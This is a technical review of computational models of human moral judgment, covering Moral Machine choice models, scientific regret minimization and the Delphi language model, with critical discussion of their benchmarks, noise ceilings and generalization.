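
Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their model of moral learning only on simulated agents. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, adapted it to the Moral Machine and fitted it to real people. They first translate the characters and circumstances into 18 abstract features, such as young, female, doctor and non-human. The value of an outcome is the weighted sum of the features of those it spares, and the probability of swerving depends on the difference between the two outcomes:

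$$u=\sum_{d=1}^{18} w_d\,x_d \qquad\qquad P(\text{swerve})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{\text{swerve}}-u_{\text{stay}})}}$$

Here $x_d$ counts how often feature $d$ occurs among those spared, and $w_d$ is how much the person cares about it. Each person $i$ has a separate set of weights, but the model assumes that these cluster around the average weights of a group $g$:

$$w_i\sim\text{Normal}(w^{g},\Sigma^{g})$$

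The matrix $\Sigma^g$ records how much the weights differ among members of the group and which weights vary together. If people who care a lot about infants usually care a lot about pregnant women too, one answer about an infant helps estimate both weights.

Kim and colleagues took the first thirteen answers from each of 10,000 people. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five, using samples of 4 to 128 people. They compared the model with three benchmarks.

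| Model | Weights apply to | Whose weights? | Accuracy as the sample grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | individual characters and circumstances | one set for everybody | improves |
| Benchmark 2 | abstract features | one set for everybody | improves |
| Benchmark 3 | abstract features | one set per person, learned separately | stays the same |
| Full model | abstract features | one set per person, drawn from a group | improves |

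The full model was the most accurate. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves without stating the figures, so the result is best read as a ranking. The model's lead over benchmark 2 suggests that people differ in their weights, and its lead over benchmark 3 suggests that eight answers are too few to learn someone's weights without also using other people's answers.

All three benchmarks are simplified versions of the full model, and all of them add up weighted features, so the test can't show that people do the same. A participant who follows the rule "never swerve" and one who weighs everything but hates swerving can give the same thirteen answers, and the model would represent both the same way.

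The 1,727 American participants took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted probability of swerving was near one half. Kim and colleagues count this as evidence that the model explains how people resolve dilemmas. It's some support, but people are usually slow when a choice is close, so any model that identified the close choices would have shown the same pattern.

*Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) later compared the hierarchical model with a deep neural network, using simulated participants. The network did better when the participants' behaviour didn't match the hierarchical model's assumptions. Because the participants were simulated, the comparison doesn't show how well real people match those assumptions.

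### Three choice models and a network

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, did compare simple models with a neural network on real decisions. They used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their simple models give each side a value and turn the values into a probability:

$$v_{\text{side}}=\sum_i u_i\,l_i+\sum_m \lambda_m f_m \qquad\qquad P(\text{save left})=\frac{e^{v_{\text{left}}}}{e^{v_{\text{left}}}+e^{v_{\text{right}}}}$$

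In the first sum, $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ on that side and $u_i$ is the utility of each. In the second, $f_m$ is 1 if principle $m$ applies to the side and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda_m$ is the strength of the principle. There are two principles. One lowers the value of a side if saving it requires the car to swerve, and the other lowers it if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally.

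Agrawal and colleagues call the model that uses only the first sum utilitarian, although few utilitarians would value an executive more than a homeless person. Their deontological model uses only the second sum, since deontological theories judge acts by rules and not just by results. The hybrid model uses both sums, so it has 22 weights, 20 for utilities and 2 for principles.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hybrid model assigns a utility of 0.8 to a girl and 0.3 to an old man. If nothing else differs, the girl has a 62 per cent chance of being saved. If she is crossing illegally and the penalty for that is 1, her side's utility falls to −0.2 and her chance falls to 38 per cent. Adding a woman to each side changes neither percentage, because her utility cancels out.

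The neural network received the same information through 42 inputs, one for each character type on each side, one for the car's position and one for the crossing signal. It had three hidden layers of 32 units and over 3,000 adjustable parameters. Unlike the hybrid model, it could give a girl on the left a different value from a girl on the right, or let her value depend on who stood next to her.

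Agrawal and colleagues trained each model on about 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this with five different splits. They split the data by dilemma instead of by individual decision, so no model was trained on anyone's answer to a test dilemma. The simple models did very well with small samples, while the network did badly. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), which reports an earlier version of the analysis, found that the network overtook the simple models at about 100,000 decisions. On the full data, the hybrid model predicted 75.6 per cent of decisions correctly and the network 76.8 per cent.

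The network also scored better on Akaike's criterion, despite its thousands of extra parameters. Spread over some 12 million training decisions, the penalty for those parameters is about 0.0003 per decision, whereas the network's advantage in log-likelihood is about 0.027. With this much data, the penalty is so small that almost any model that fits slightly better will also score better on the criterion.

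### Scientific regret minimization

The network's 1.2-point lead meant that the hybrid model was missing something. Researchers usually look for what a model is missing in its largest residuals, the cases where its predictions are furthest from people's answers. Agrawal and colleagues argue that in a very large dataset, these residuals will mostly reflect noise in the answers. They propose comparing the simple model's predictions with the network's instead, so that the model is judged only on errors it could have avoided. They call this method scientific regret minimization.

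Let $f$ be the true pattern of people's judgments, $g$ the simple model, $\hat f$ the network, and $y$ the data, which equal $f$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared difference between the data and the simple model is then

$$E[(y-g)^2]=E[(f-g)^2]+\sigma^2$$

and the average squared difference between the network and the simple model is

$$E[(\hat f-g)^2]=E[(f-g)^2]+2E[(f-g)(\hat f-f)]+E[(\hat f-f)^2]$$

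Researchers want to know $f-g$, the simple model's real mistakes. Both expressions contain it, along with some contamination. The network is the better guide when its contamination is smaller:

$$2E[(f-g)(\hat f-f)]+E[(\hat f-f)^2]<\sigma^2$$

The first term on the left depends on whether the network's errors are related to the simple model's, and the second is the network's own error. Suppose the noise in a typical dilemma's percentage has a standard deviation of 10 points, the network is typically off by 4 points, and the two models' errors are unrelated. The comparison is then 16 against 100, which strongly favors the network.

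Nobody can check the inequality directly, because $f$ is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that it held once the network predicted better than the simple model. This is a reasonable working rule, but better prediction only shows that the network's error is smaller than the simple model's, not that it is smaller than the noise.

Agrawal and colleagues' best example is the hybrid model's largest raw residual. In this dilemma, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, over 99 per cent of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The hybrid model predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, in which between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of participants chose to kill the humans. A psychologist who took the largest residual at face value would have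 tried to explain a majority preference for saving the animals that did not appear in the similar dilemmas.

Agrawal and colleagues describe this residual as noise, but it can't be the ordinary noise in their equations. If the true figure were 16.8 per cent, chance would typically move the result for 649 people by about 1.5 points, and this result is more than 80 points away. For another dilemma, the network predicted 44 per cent, but the recorded figure from 1,124 participants is 0.0 per cent. Something else must have gone wrong, perhaps automated answers or a recording fault. The network is still useful, because it learns from thousands of neighbouring dilemmas and a few corrupted ones barely affect it. But it would also miss a real exception confined to one dilemma, so the check against 44 similar cases is more persuasive than the network's prediction alone.

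### What the network had found

The hybrid model and the network differed most on dilemmas that set humans against animals. In one dilemma from the earlier analysis, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. About 78 per cent of participants saved the woman. The network predicted 80 per cent and the hybrid model only 41, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the higher value it gave the woman. People seem to ignore those considerations when the choice is between humans and animals. A second cluster of errors involved old people and children.

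These are two of the six contrasts around which the Moral Machine's designers built their dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues added all six to the model as principles. In later rounds they added other contrasts, such as pregnant women or doctors versus other people, and then combinations of these with the crossing signal and the car's position.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 0.631 |
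| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Hybrid with the six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "save left" decision above a randomly chosen "save right" one. The additions closed about five-sixths of the gap in AUC and all of it in accuracy. An automatic search did less well. It began with 1,562 features, including two- and three-way interactions, kept 181, and reached 75.8 per cent.

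Agrawal and colleagues stopped adding features when the two models' scores were as close as possible, so the test scores helped to choose the model. With around three million held-out decisions, this can't have raised its score much. A more serious problem is that we don't know how close 76.8 per cent is to the noise ceiling, the best score any model could get. They give an upper bound of 80.4 per cent, which they calculated by taking the majority answer to each dilemma and scoring it against the same answers. This overstates the ceiling. If only one person has judged a dilemma, the majority answer is always right. If three people judge a dilemma on which the population is evenly split, it will be right 75 per cent of the time on average, although a prediction made without seeing their answers could not beat 50 per cent. It is unclear how far the true ceiling is below 80.4 per cent, and therefore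 how much the network itself has missed.

The final model is also more complex than the one it replaced. Its published list of weights has 211 entries instead of 22, and they are hard to interpret individually. For example, a man's utility (0.339) is close to a dog's (0.333), but a separate humans-versus-animals principle, with a weight of 1.034, now accounts for most of the difference in how participants valued them. Agrawal and colleagues call the model entirely interpretable, and anyone can trace how it reaches a prediction. But a reader has to consult a dozen or so other entries to work out how much a dog's life counts.

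The six contrasts may reflect the website as well as its visitors. Agrawal and colleagues infer that participants noticed what kind of dilemma they were facing and judged it accordingly, which could be right. But twelve dilemmas in every session came from these six templates, so a feature that identifies the template could also be correcting for the simple model's failures on the combinations that template tends to produce. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) aims to automate the comparison of models, but separating these two explanations would still take dilemmas from a different generator.

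### Three preregistered experiments

Searching a large dataset for patterns always turns up some that aren't real, so Agrawal and colleagues preregistered three predictions and recruited 2,086 new participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant judged 28 dilemmas, 14 of which tested the predictions.

The first prediction was that people would be less willing to save a criminal than another human when the alternative was a dog. Participants saved criminals 9 to 24 percentage points less often than homeless men, old men or ordinary men, and all eighteen comparisons were statistically significant. Agrawal and colleagues call this criminal dehumanization, because their model had needed a special feature to remove the preference for humans over animals when the human was a criminal.

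The experiment doesn't test that interpretation. In the plain hybrid model, a criminal would also lose to a dog more often than a man would, just because criminals have a lower utility. What the hybrid model does imply is an equation:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{man over dog})}{P(\text{dog over man})}-\ln\frac{P(\text{criminal over dog})}{P(\text{dog over criminal})}=\ln\frac{P(\text{man over criminal})}{P(\text{criminal over man})}$$

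If people spared criminals over dogs even less often than their choices between criminals and men would predict, that would be evidence that they exclude criminals from a protected category. To test this, the experiment would have needed some dilemmas with a man on one side and a criminal on the other.

The second prediction concerned children who cross illegally. In the Moral Machine data, 66 per cent of participants saved a girl who was crossing illegally in front of the car when the alternative was an old woman. When a woman accompanied each of them, only 53 per cent saved the girl's side. The hybrid model can't explain this, because the two women cancel out. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who don't know better, but not when an adult is with them. They predicted a difference in the four comparisons where the child's side was crossing illegally and none in the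 other eight. The difference was significant in three of the four and in one of the other eight.

However, the manuscript's supplementary table shows the four differences in the opposite direction, with participants saving the young side 5 to 8 points *more* often when an adult was present. The column headings may be swapped, since the text describes the effect as a replication. The significance levels don't settle this, because a chi-squared test would be just as significant for an effect in the wrong direction. Someone should check the table against the public data.

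The third experiment had the most demanding predictions. It tested how people judge a pedestrian when there is no crossing signal. The Moral Machine data suggested that people treat a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser, but treat a man or a large person almost as if he or she were crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues call this asymmetric responsibility. They predicted four differences from the halfway point and four non-differences, and all eight predictions were correct. For example, participants saved an adult man in the car's path 14 per cent of the time when there was no signal, compared with an average of 25 per cent across the two conditions with a signal. The S-shaped curve in the choice model would produce some of this gap anyway, but probably only about 2 of the 11 percentage points.

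### How new the cases were

These experiments used new participants but not new dilemmas. Every dilemma in the first experiment, for instance, already had more than 1,500 answers in the Moral Machine data. The experiments therefore show that the patterns weren't accidents of the original sample, which was the main worry about an exploratory method, but not that the model can predict judgments about new dilemmas.

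They also tested only the direction of the effects, although the fitted model gives a percentage for every dilemma. The percentages changed a good deal between the two samples, as they did here when the car was heading for the human:

| Human's crossing status | Criminal saved over dog: Moral Machine | Criminal saved over dog: new sample | Man saved over dog: Moral Machine | Man saved over dog: new sample |
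|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 50% | 65% | 81% | 89% |
| No signal | 44% | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| Illegal | 37% | 63% | 66% | 81% |

A model that had learned the first sample's percentages perfectly would have predicted that participants choose to save criminals over dogs about half the time. In the new sample, they did so about two-thirds of the time. The new participants were paid and had to pass attention checks, which may account for some of the change.

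The random splits in the main analysis are a weak test for a different reason. The held-out dilemmas were new, but the training data contained all twenty characters, in every kind of crossing and on both sides of the road. If a test dilemma set a girl and a woman against two old men, the training data would usually include one with a boy in place of the girl. A model could therefore do well by combining the answers to similar dilemmas, without identifying anything that people care about. Kim and colleagues' test has the same limitation, since each person's last five dilemmas came from the same generator as the first eight.

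Researchers could run a harder test on the existing data by fitting the models to the twelve templated dilemmas and scoring them on the random ones. Each session's random dilemma can mix people and animals on the same side, which the templates seldom do. The six contrasts would contribute little there, so the final model would have to rely on its utilities for individual characters, which are nearly as high for a dog as for a man. If people disagreed with that, the 22-weight hybrid might well predict their choices better than its 211-weight successor.

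### Whether forced choices misstate people's views

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose between two groups and could not say that the car should ignore who the pedestrians were. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this makes people appear prejudiced. They asked people in Britain and the United States how self-driving cars should be programmed. Given only two options, 87.7 per cent of participants chose to save women over men, but 97.9 per cent chose to treat both equally when that option was added.

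A second study replaced "treat equally" with a car that decides whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent wanted it to favour people who obey the law. In a third study, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considers age, gender and status.

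In a reply published with the critique, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the original third one. The third option could just as accurately have said that the car kills children and the elderly indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. With the second study's wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions. Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing, and that if millions had done so, the results would have shown no preference about age.

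They also had unpublished data of their own. After a session, visitors could move nine sliders to show how much each consideration should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 people who used the sliders, most of the strong preferences in the original data remained strong, including the one for saving the young. For gender and fitness, where the original preferences were weak, the most common answer was equality. The only clear conflict was over social status. Visitors favoured high-status characters in their choices, but mostly indicated on the sliders that status shouldn't count.

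The sliders don't fully answer the objection, because each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices. Almost everybody moved at least one slider, but people often stay too close to a starting point they are given. The slider results on age are also still hard to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's, where about 80 per cent of participants wanted children and the elderly treated equally.

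Whichever method comes closer to people's considered views, the dispute shows a limit on what the choice models can explain. A person who thinks gender should be irrelevant still has to click on one of the pictures, and a very slight preference may decide which. The model then records a weight for gender, which helps predict the next click but gives no reason to expect that 98 per cent of people would reject the distinction if they could. The network has more parameters but the same limit, because it also outputs only a choice between left and right.

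### Evidence from risky choice

A common argument for simple models is that they transfer better to new situations because they contain the right structure. The Moral Machine studies didn't test this, but Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested it for choices about money in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. Their data come from 44 groups of participants who had stated their certainty equivalents for lotteries. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount someone considers just as good as a gamble, such as $3 for an even chance of $10 or nothing.

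Andrews and colleagues compared two economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods, one of them a random forest. Expected utility theory has one adjustable parameter here, and cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to distort probabilities, has four. When the researchers fitted and tested all four within the same group of participants, both flexible methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the random forest's.

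They then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the lowest error any model achieved when fitted directly to the new group. The middle 90 per cent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest, the more flexible method, sometimes predicted as well as prospect theory but did much worse when it failed.

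The flexible methods had trouble with new lotteries, not new people. Andrews and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that the random forest had overfitted to the quirks of one group. Thirty of the groups came from a single study that used almost exactly the same 27 lotteries in every country. Among those groups, the flexible and economic models had practically identical ranges of error.

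They illustrate this with a person who values the even chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory can fit that answer, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for everything. A second lottery pays $20 with a 10 per cent chance and $10 otherwise, and somebody values it at $11. Expected utility theory predicts about $10.80. The tree still predicts $3, although the lottery can't pay less than $10.

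If moral judgment works similarly, flexible and constrained models should do about equally well on the Moral Machine tests, because the characters and circumstances stayed the same. We could then learn little from their matching scores about which would predict better in new kinds of cases. The analogy has limits, though. Economists had refined prospect theory over decades and many kinds of lottery, whereas Agrawal and colleagues built their final model by repeatedly correcting it to match one network on one dataset, so it may share the network's weaknesses as well as its accuracy.

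An elderly doctor would make a good first test. The Moral Machine has old people and doctors, but no character who is both. Kim and colleagues' model already gives a prediction for her because it adds separate weights for the two features. The models in Agrawal and colleagues' study have no input for such a character, so someone would have to decide how to describe her before those models could make a prediction.

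## Delphi and learning from millions of crowd judgments

Delphi is a language model that predicts moral judgments about any short description in English, whereas the Moral Machine models can handle only characters and circumstances listed in advance. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced it, along with a public website, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and published a revised account in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They trained it on about 1.7 million crowd judgments and gave it no moral rules, so its answers to new cases show how well a model can do by fitting alone. For example, it calls "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad.

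### What the 1.7 million judgments are

The training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combine five older crowdsourced datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Entries in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | rules of thumb about situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | short narratives with a moral and an immoral way to reach the same goal | 144,000 |
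| Scruples | pairs of situations to compare | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Frames | online posts, labelled for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | short everyday scenarios with uncontroversial answers | 20,948 |

Most entries are free-form, in which Delphi reads a situation, labels it good, discretionary (up to the individual) or bad, and adds a few words such as "it's rude". In the yes/no format, it reads a moral claim and agrees or disagrees. Jiang and colleagues made these claims from rules of thumb. For example, Delphi should answer "yes, it is kind" to "It is kind to protect the feelings of others", and "no, it is kind" to a reversed version with "rude" in place of "kind". In the third format, which has far fewer entries, Delphi compares two situations.

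Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, so each one supplies about five entries. A free-form rule typically appears as a plain action and as a question, each with and without the original situation. All four versions have the same verdict, so the added context never changes the answer within a set. Delphi could learn when context does matter only by comparing different actions.

### Training and held-out scores

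Jiang and colleagues started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 that had already been trained on common-sense questions. They trained it further on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours and kept some of the entries for testing.

The test would be trivial if Delphi had trained on the question form of a rule and then been tested on the plain form. The researchers seem to have kept all versions of an action in the same part of the split. In the published counts, the number of free-form Social Chemistry entries in each part is a multiple of four, and the number of Moral Stories entries is a multiple of twelve (two actions in six versions each). But the 292,000 rules cover only 104,000 situations, so Delphi may have trained on one rule about a situation and been tested on another.

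| Task | Delphi | GPT-3, 30 examples | GPT-3, no examples | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form: good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| Free-form: bad or not | 93.5% | 68.9% | 52.3% | 66.1% |
| Yes/no: agree or disagree | 98.0% | 82.2% | 68.1% | 50.0% |
| Evaluators find the free-form wording plausible | 91.2% | 83.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Evaluators find the yes/no wording plausible | 94.3% | 81.6% | not tested | not tested |

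The headline scores of 92.8 per cent for Delphi and 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model, measure different things. Delphi's score averages the last two rows, in which paid evaluators said whether its wording was plausible. GPT-3's score averages its accuracy at choosing labels in the second and third rows. Delphi averages about 96 per cent on the same two rows, so it does outperform GPT-3, but always giving the most common label scores 58 per cent.

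Part of the lead also comes from knowing how the annotators used their labels. Eating apples, for instance, counts as discretionary rather than good. Thirty worked examples raised GPT-3's label accuracy by 14 points or more on both two-way tasks. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent with just 0.1 per cent of the Norm Bank's training entries, roughly a thousand, and the rest of the data raised that only to 93.2 per cent. Much of what it needed to predict crowd judgments must therefore have come from its earlier training.

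GPT-3.5 scored 79.4 per cent without examples and GPT-4 scored 79.5. Jiang and colleagues report no results for newer general-purpose models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so these scores don't show how well current models would do. Current models may also have seen the test cases in training, as with MoralExceptQA.

### Adding details to a simple act

As a harder test, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple acts. Delphi got 88.7 per cent right. GPT-3 got 75.4 per cent with three worked examples and 72.6 per cent with thirty. The 16.1-point lead reported in 2025 is over the weaker GPT-3 result. When a detail changed people's judgment, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases.

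One chain of examples starts with ignoring a phone call, which Delphi labels rude. Most people would excuse ignoring a friend's call at work, but not the boss's. Outside working hours, these judgments should reverse.

| Ignoring a phone call from... | During working hours | Outside working hours |
|---|---|---|
| my friend | okay | rude |
| my boss | wrong | okay |

The verdict turned where it should in both rows. That is more informative than it may look, because Delphi could not have done it by adding up fixed scores for phrases. Suppose that $F$ and $B$ are the scores for the friend and the boss, $D$ and $O$ are the scores for during and outside working hours, and a positive total means approval. Then

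$$F+D>0>F+O \;\Rightarrow\; D>O \qquad\qquad B+D<0<B+O \;\Rightarrow\; D<O$$

and no scores satisfy both. Adding "if I'm in a meeting" to the boss's call during working hours turned the verdict again, from wrong to okay. Delphi had therefore picked up how these details interact. It need not have learned a principle about what employees owe their employers, since people write about bosses and after-hours calls all the time.

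Another chain is harder to interpret. Delphi rates driving a friend to the airport as good and doing it drunk as irresponsible. For driving in the morning after being drunk last night, it outputs "you shouldn't". The word "drunk" may have triggered that answer, but many people would also worry that the driver hasn't sobered up. Changing "last night" to "last year" would remove that worry.

Visitors to the Delphi website looked for failures. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes a series of questions about spending on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi rated $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. Most people would call the spending wasteful well before $15 million. Delphi may just have processed large numbers badly, which would be more like a participant misreading a vignette than like a mistaken view about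 extravagance. Asking it which of two sums is larger would help distinguish these explanations.

A good-sounding reason could also soften Delphi's verdict too much. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' admission that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, which being in a hurry does not excuse. Delphi rated "mass genocide" as bad but "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. But it didn't accept every reason, since it judged that killing a bear was okay to save a child and wrong to please a child.

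### Changing only the group

Jiang and colleagues also inserted the names of 213 social groups into 38 statements about human rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property", which produced 8,094 statements. They assumed that every group has every right and counted any disagreement from Delphi as bias. The statements work like a large collection of minimal pairs, since any difference between Delphi's answers for two groups on the same right must come from the groups' names.

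Delphi gave the wrong answer to 1.3 per cent of the statements, or about 105. The errors were concentrated on certain groups, with a rate of 6.07 per cent for those defined by social class or wealth, such as homeless people, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said that people *should* have each right, the overall rate fell to 0.2 per cent. The original wording is ambiguous, because a person who says that poor people don't have a right may be objecting that they are denied it in practice. This ambiguity probably explains many of the errors, but not why a few groups still got different answers with the new wording.

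The researchers didn't ask people to judge these statements, so the experiment measures consistency rather than agreement with human judgment. It is still useful here because someone who held the principle that everyone has these rights would have no reason to make exceptions for homeless people. To reduce the errors, the researchers had annotators check and correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the website, and added the results to the training data. The error rate on the original wording fell to 0.7 per cent.

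### How adversarial filtering makes a test harder

Writing difficult cases by hand is slow, and the author has to guess which shortcuts a model might use. Adversarial filtering automates the search for such cases. Researchers train one or more models on part of a dataset, test them on the rest, and keep mainly the cases that these models get wrong. If the models relied on shortcuts, such as treating any sentence with "stole" as describing a wrong, the remaining cases will be the ones where those shortcuts fail.

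Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used this method for ETHICS, their 2020 benchmark from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. ETHICS covers justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. It has an ordinary test set and a filtered "hard" one. The models they fine-tuned did worse on the hard set, often by a wide margin.

A drop of this kind is easy to over-interpret, because filtering concentrates labelling errors in the cases that remain. Suppose 30 of 1,000 cases have the wrong label. A filtering model that uses only word cues gets 900 right and misses 100, including the 30 mislabelled ones. These 100 become the hard set. Any other model that uses the same cues will score zero on it, as intended. But someone with perfect moral judgment will also score lower, falling from 97 per cent on the full set to 70 per cent on the hard one. Researchers therefore have to measure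 the noise ceiling again after filtering, by asking new people to judge the remaining cases.

Delphi had already trained on the short common-sense scenarios from ETHICS, but not on the other material. Jiang and colleagues gave it 100 training examples for each task and tested it on both the ordinary and the hard sets. It beat T5 and UNICORN, which were given the same examples, by 2.5 to 100.9 per cent. These are relative improvements, so the largest means that Delphi was about twice as accurate as the other model, which must have scored below 50 per cent. The Norm Bank training evidently helped Delphi learn related tasks, which is some evidence of transfer, though a model could also benefit from having learned which words people associate with wrongdoing.

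### Whether the crowd's verdicts contain principles

Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the project in 2022. According to *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), their criticism was that the Delphi team aimed at normative ethics, which is about how people ought to act, but used a method that can only describe what people think. Averaging annotators' opinions does not produce a moral theory, however many annotators there are.

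Jiang and colleagues largely accept this in their later paper. In the earlier one, they wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8 per cent of the time. In 2025, they wrote that its predictions match crowdworkers' labels, which they don't necessarily endorse. They still reject the broader pessimism about teaching morality to machines, citing research in law, anthropology and psychology that has found a good deal of moral agreement between societies.

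An average of verdicts isn't a psychological theory either. Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to a procedure Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher would collect many people's judgments and then look for the patterns behind them. Delphi's training data supplies the collected judgments. If training also captured the patterns, they are spread across 11 billion parameters, and nobody has written them down. Delphi's held-out accuracy is good evidence of observational adequacy, but descriptive adequacy would require someone to state the principles.

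Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, looked for signs of principles in Delphi's answers by giving it standard morality questionnaires. Despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to reflect the moral principles associated with its annotators' demographic groups. The annotators were mostly educated white Americans, and Delphi also calls it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people consider it offensive. A model could show this pattern because it had learned the annotators' principles, or because it had learned only which phrases they approve of. Questionnaire scores can't distinguish these explanations unless the principle and the usual wording favor different answers on some of the questions.

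Jiang and colleagues proposed adding explicit moral constraints to correct Delphi's mistakes. Their hybrid system first collects Delphi's verdicts on a situation, on its parts and on several paraphrases. It adds verdicts from rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten principles of common morality, such as "do not kill". It then decides which verdicts to keep by maximising

$$\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij},\qquad x_{ij}\le 2-x_i-x_j$$

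Here $x_i$ is 1 if the system keeps verdict $i$ and 0 if it drops it. The second sum runs over pairs of contradictory verdicts, and each pair adds 1 unless the system keeps both. Verdicts on the whole situation and its paraphrases have weight $w_i = 3$, and all others have weight 1. The system therefore drops Delphi's original verdict if it contradicts more than three of the verdicts the system keeps. The final answer is the majority verdict among those that remain.

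In the genocide example, the original verdict was neutral, but Delphi judged both "in order to achieve a greater good" and "in the name of the greater good" to be bad. With these and the rules on the other side, the final answer was bad. On morally charged website queries that Delphi had found difficult, the hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate, and on the Norm Bank it was 2.0 points less accurate. If Delphi had already applied a stable rule against killing, adding one should have made little difference. Some of the gain, though, may have come from averaging over paraphrases. A version with the paraphrases and without Gert's rules would show how much. The verdicts on genocide in any case depended on wording that hardly changes the meaning, and this counts against a principle more directly than the overall scores do. (The next section deals with reworded vignettes.)

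### Resemblance to training cases

Liu and colleagues think fine-tuned models have trouble with new moral situations because the models learn which situations people describe in similar language, while morally similar situations may have little language in common. In one of their examples, annotators had put kicking a child out of his birthday party in the same category as not telling one's mother about smoking weed. The category was authority, one of the "moral foundations" that some psychologists use to classify moral concerns.

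In their first experiments, they trained BERT, a small language model, to sort situations and rules of thumb into these categories. With 7,500 examples, it could learn the training rules almost perfectly, but it did much worse on unseen ones. They then reduced the task to two categories and increased the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples. Accuracy on unseen examples barely rose on the moral tasks, although it rose towards 100 per cent on a comparison task, telling positive from negative sentiment.

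The plateau suggests that more data of the same kind won't help, but accuracy would also stop rising if the model had reached the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy that disagreement among annotators allows. People may well disagree more about whether smoking in secret is a matter of authority than about whether a sentence is positive, where disagreement is rare. Without a measure of agreement between annotators, the comparison can't show that a flaw in the model caused the plateau.

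Liu and colleagues next fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to produce verdicts. They used 10,000 examples from Social Chemistry or from a collection of chatbot replies. For each test situation, they drew a random sample of training situations and gave each one a score:

$$S=\cos(h_{\text{train}},h_{\text{test}})\times P(\text{training verdict}\mid\text{training situation})$$

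The first factor measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two situations are, and the second measures how well the model has learned the training case. The researchers then split the sample into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. For 97.1 to 99.8 per cent of test situations, the model was more inclined to give the verdicts from the higher-scoring half, compared with the 50 per cent one would expect if similarity made no difference.

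This is strong evidence that the models treat similar cases alike, but it doesn't show what kind of similarity matters. A model that had learned to represent consent or harm would place situations that share those features close together and get the same result. The experiment would be evidence against the models using principles only if the similarity were in the wording.

The researchers tried to check this by measuring how often the ten most similar training situations fell under the same moral foundation as the test situation. Having the model name the foundation before its verdict roughly doubled the overlap between its words and the annotators' on Social Chemistry, from 0.23 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in most comparisons it did not make the closest training situations more likely to share the foundation. The researchers conclude that the improvement came from matching language.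 However, on the sentiment task, which models do very well, only about half of the closest training sentences had the same label as the test sentence. Since the measure doesn't detect success there, a low result on the moral tasks is weak evidence of failure.

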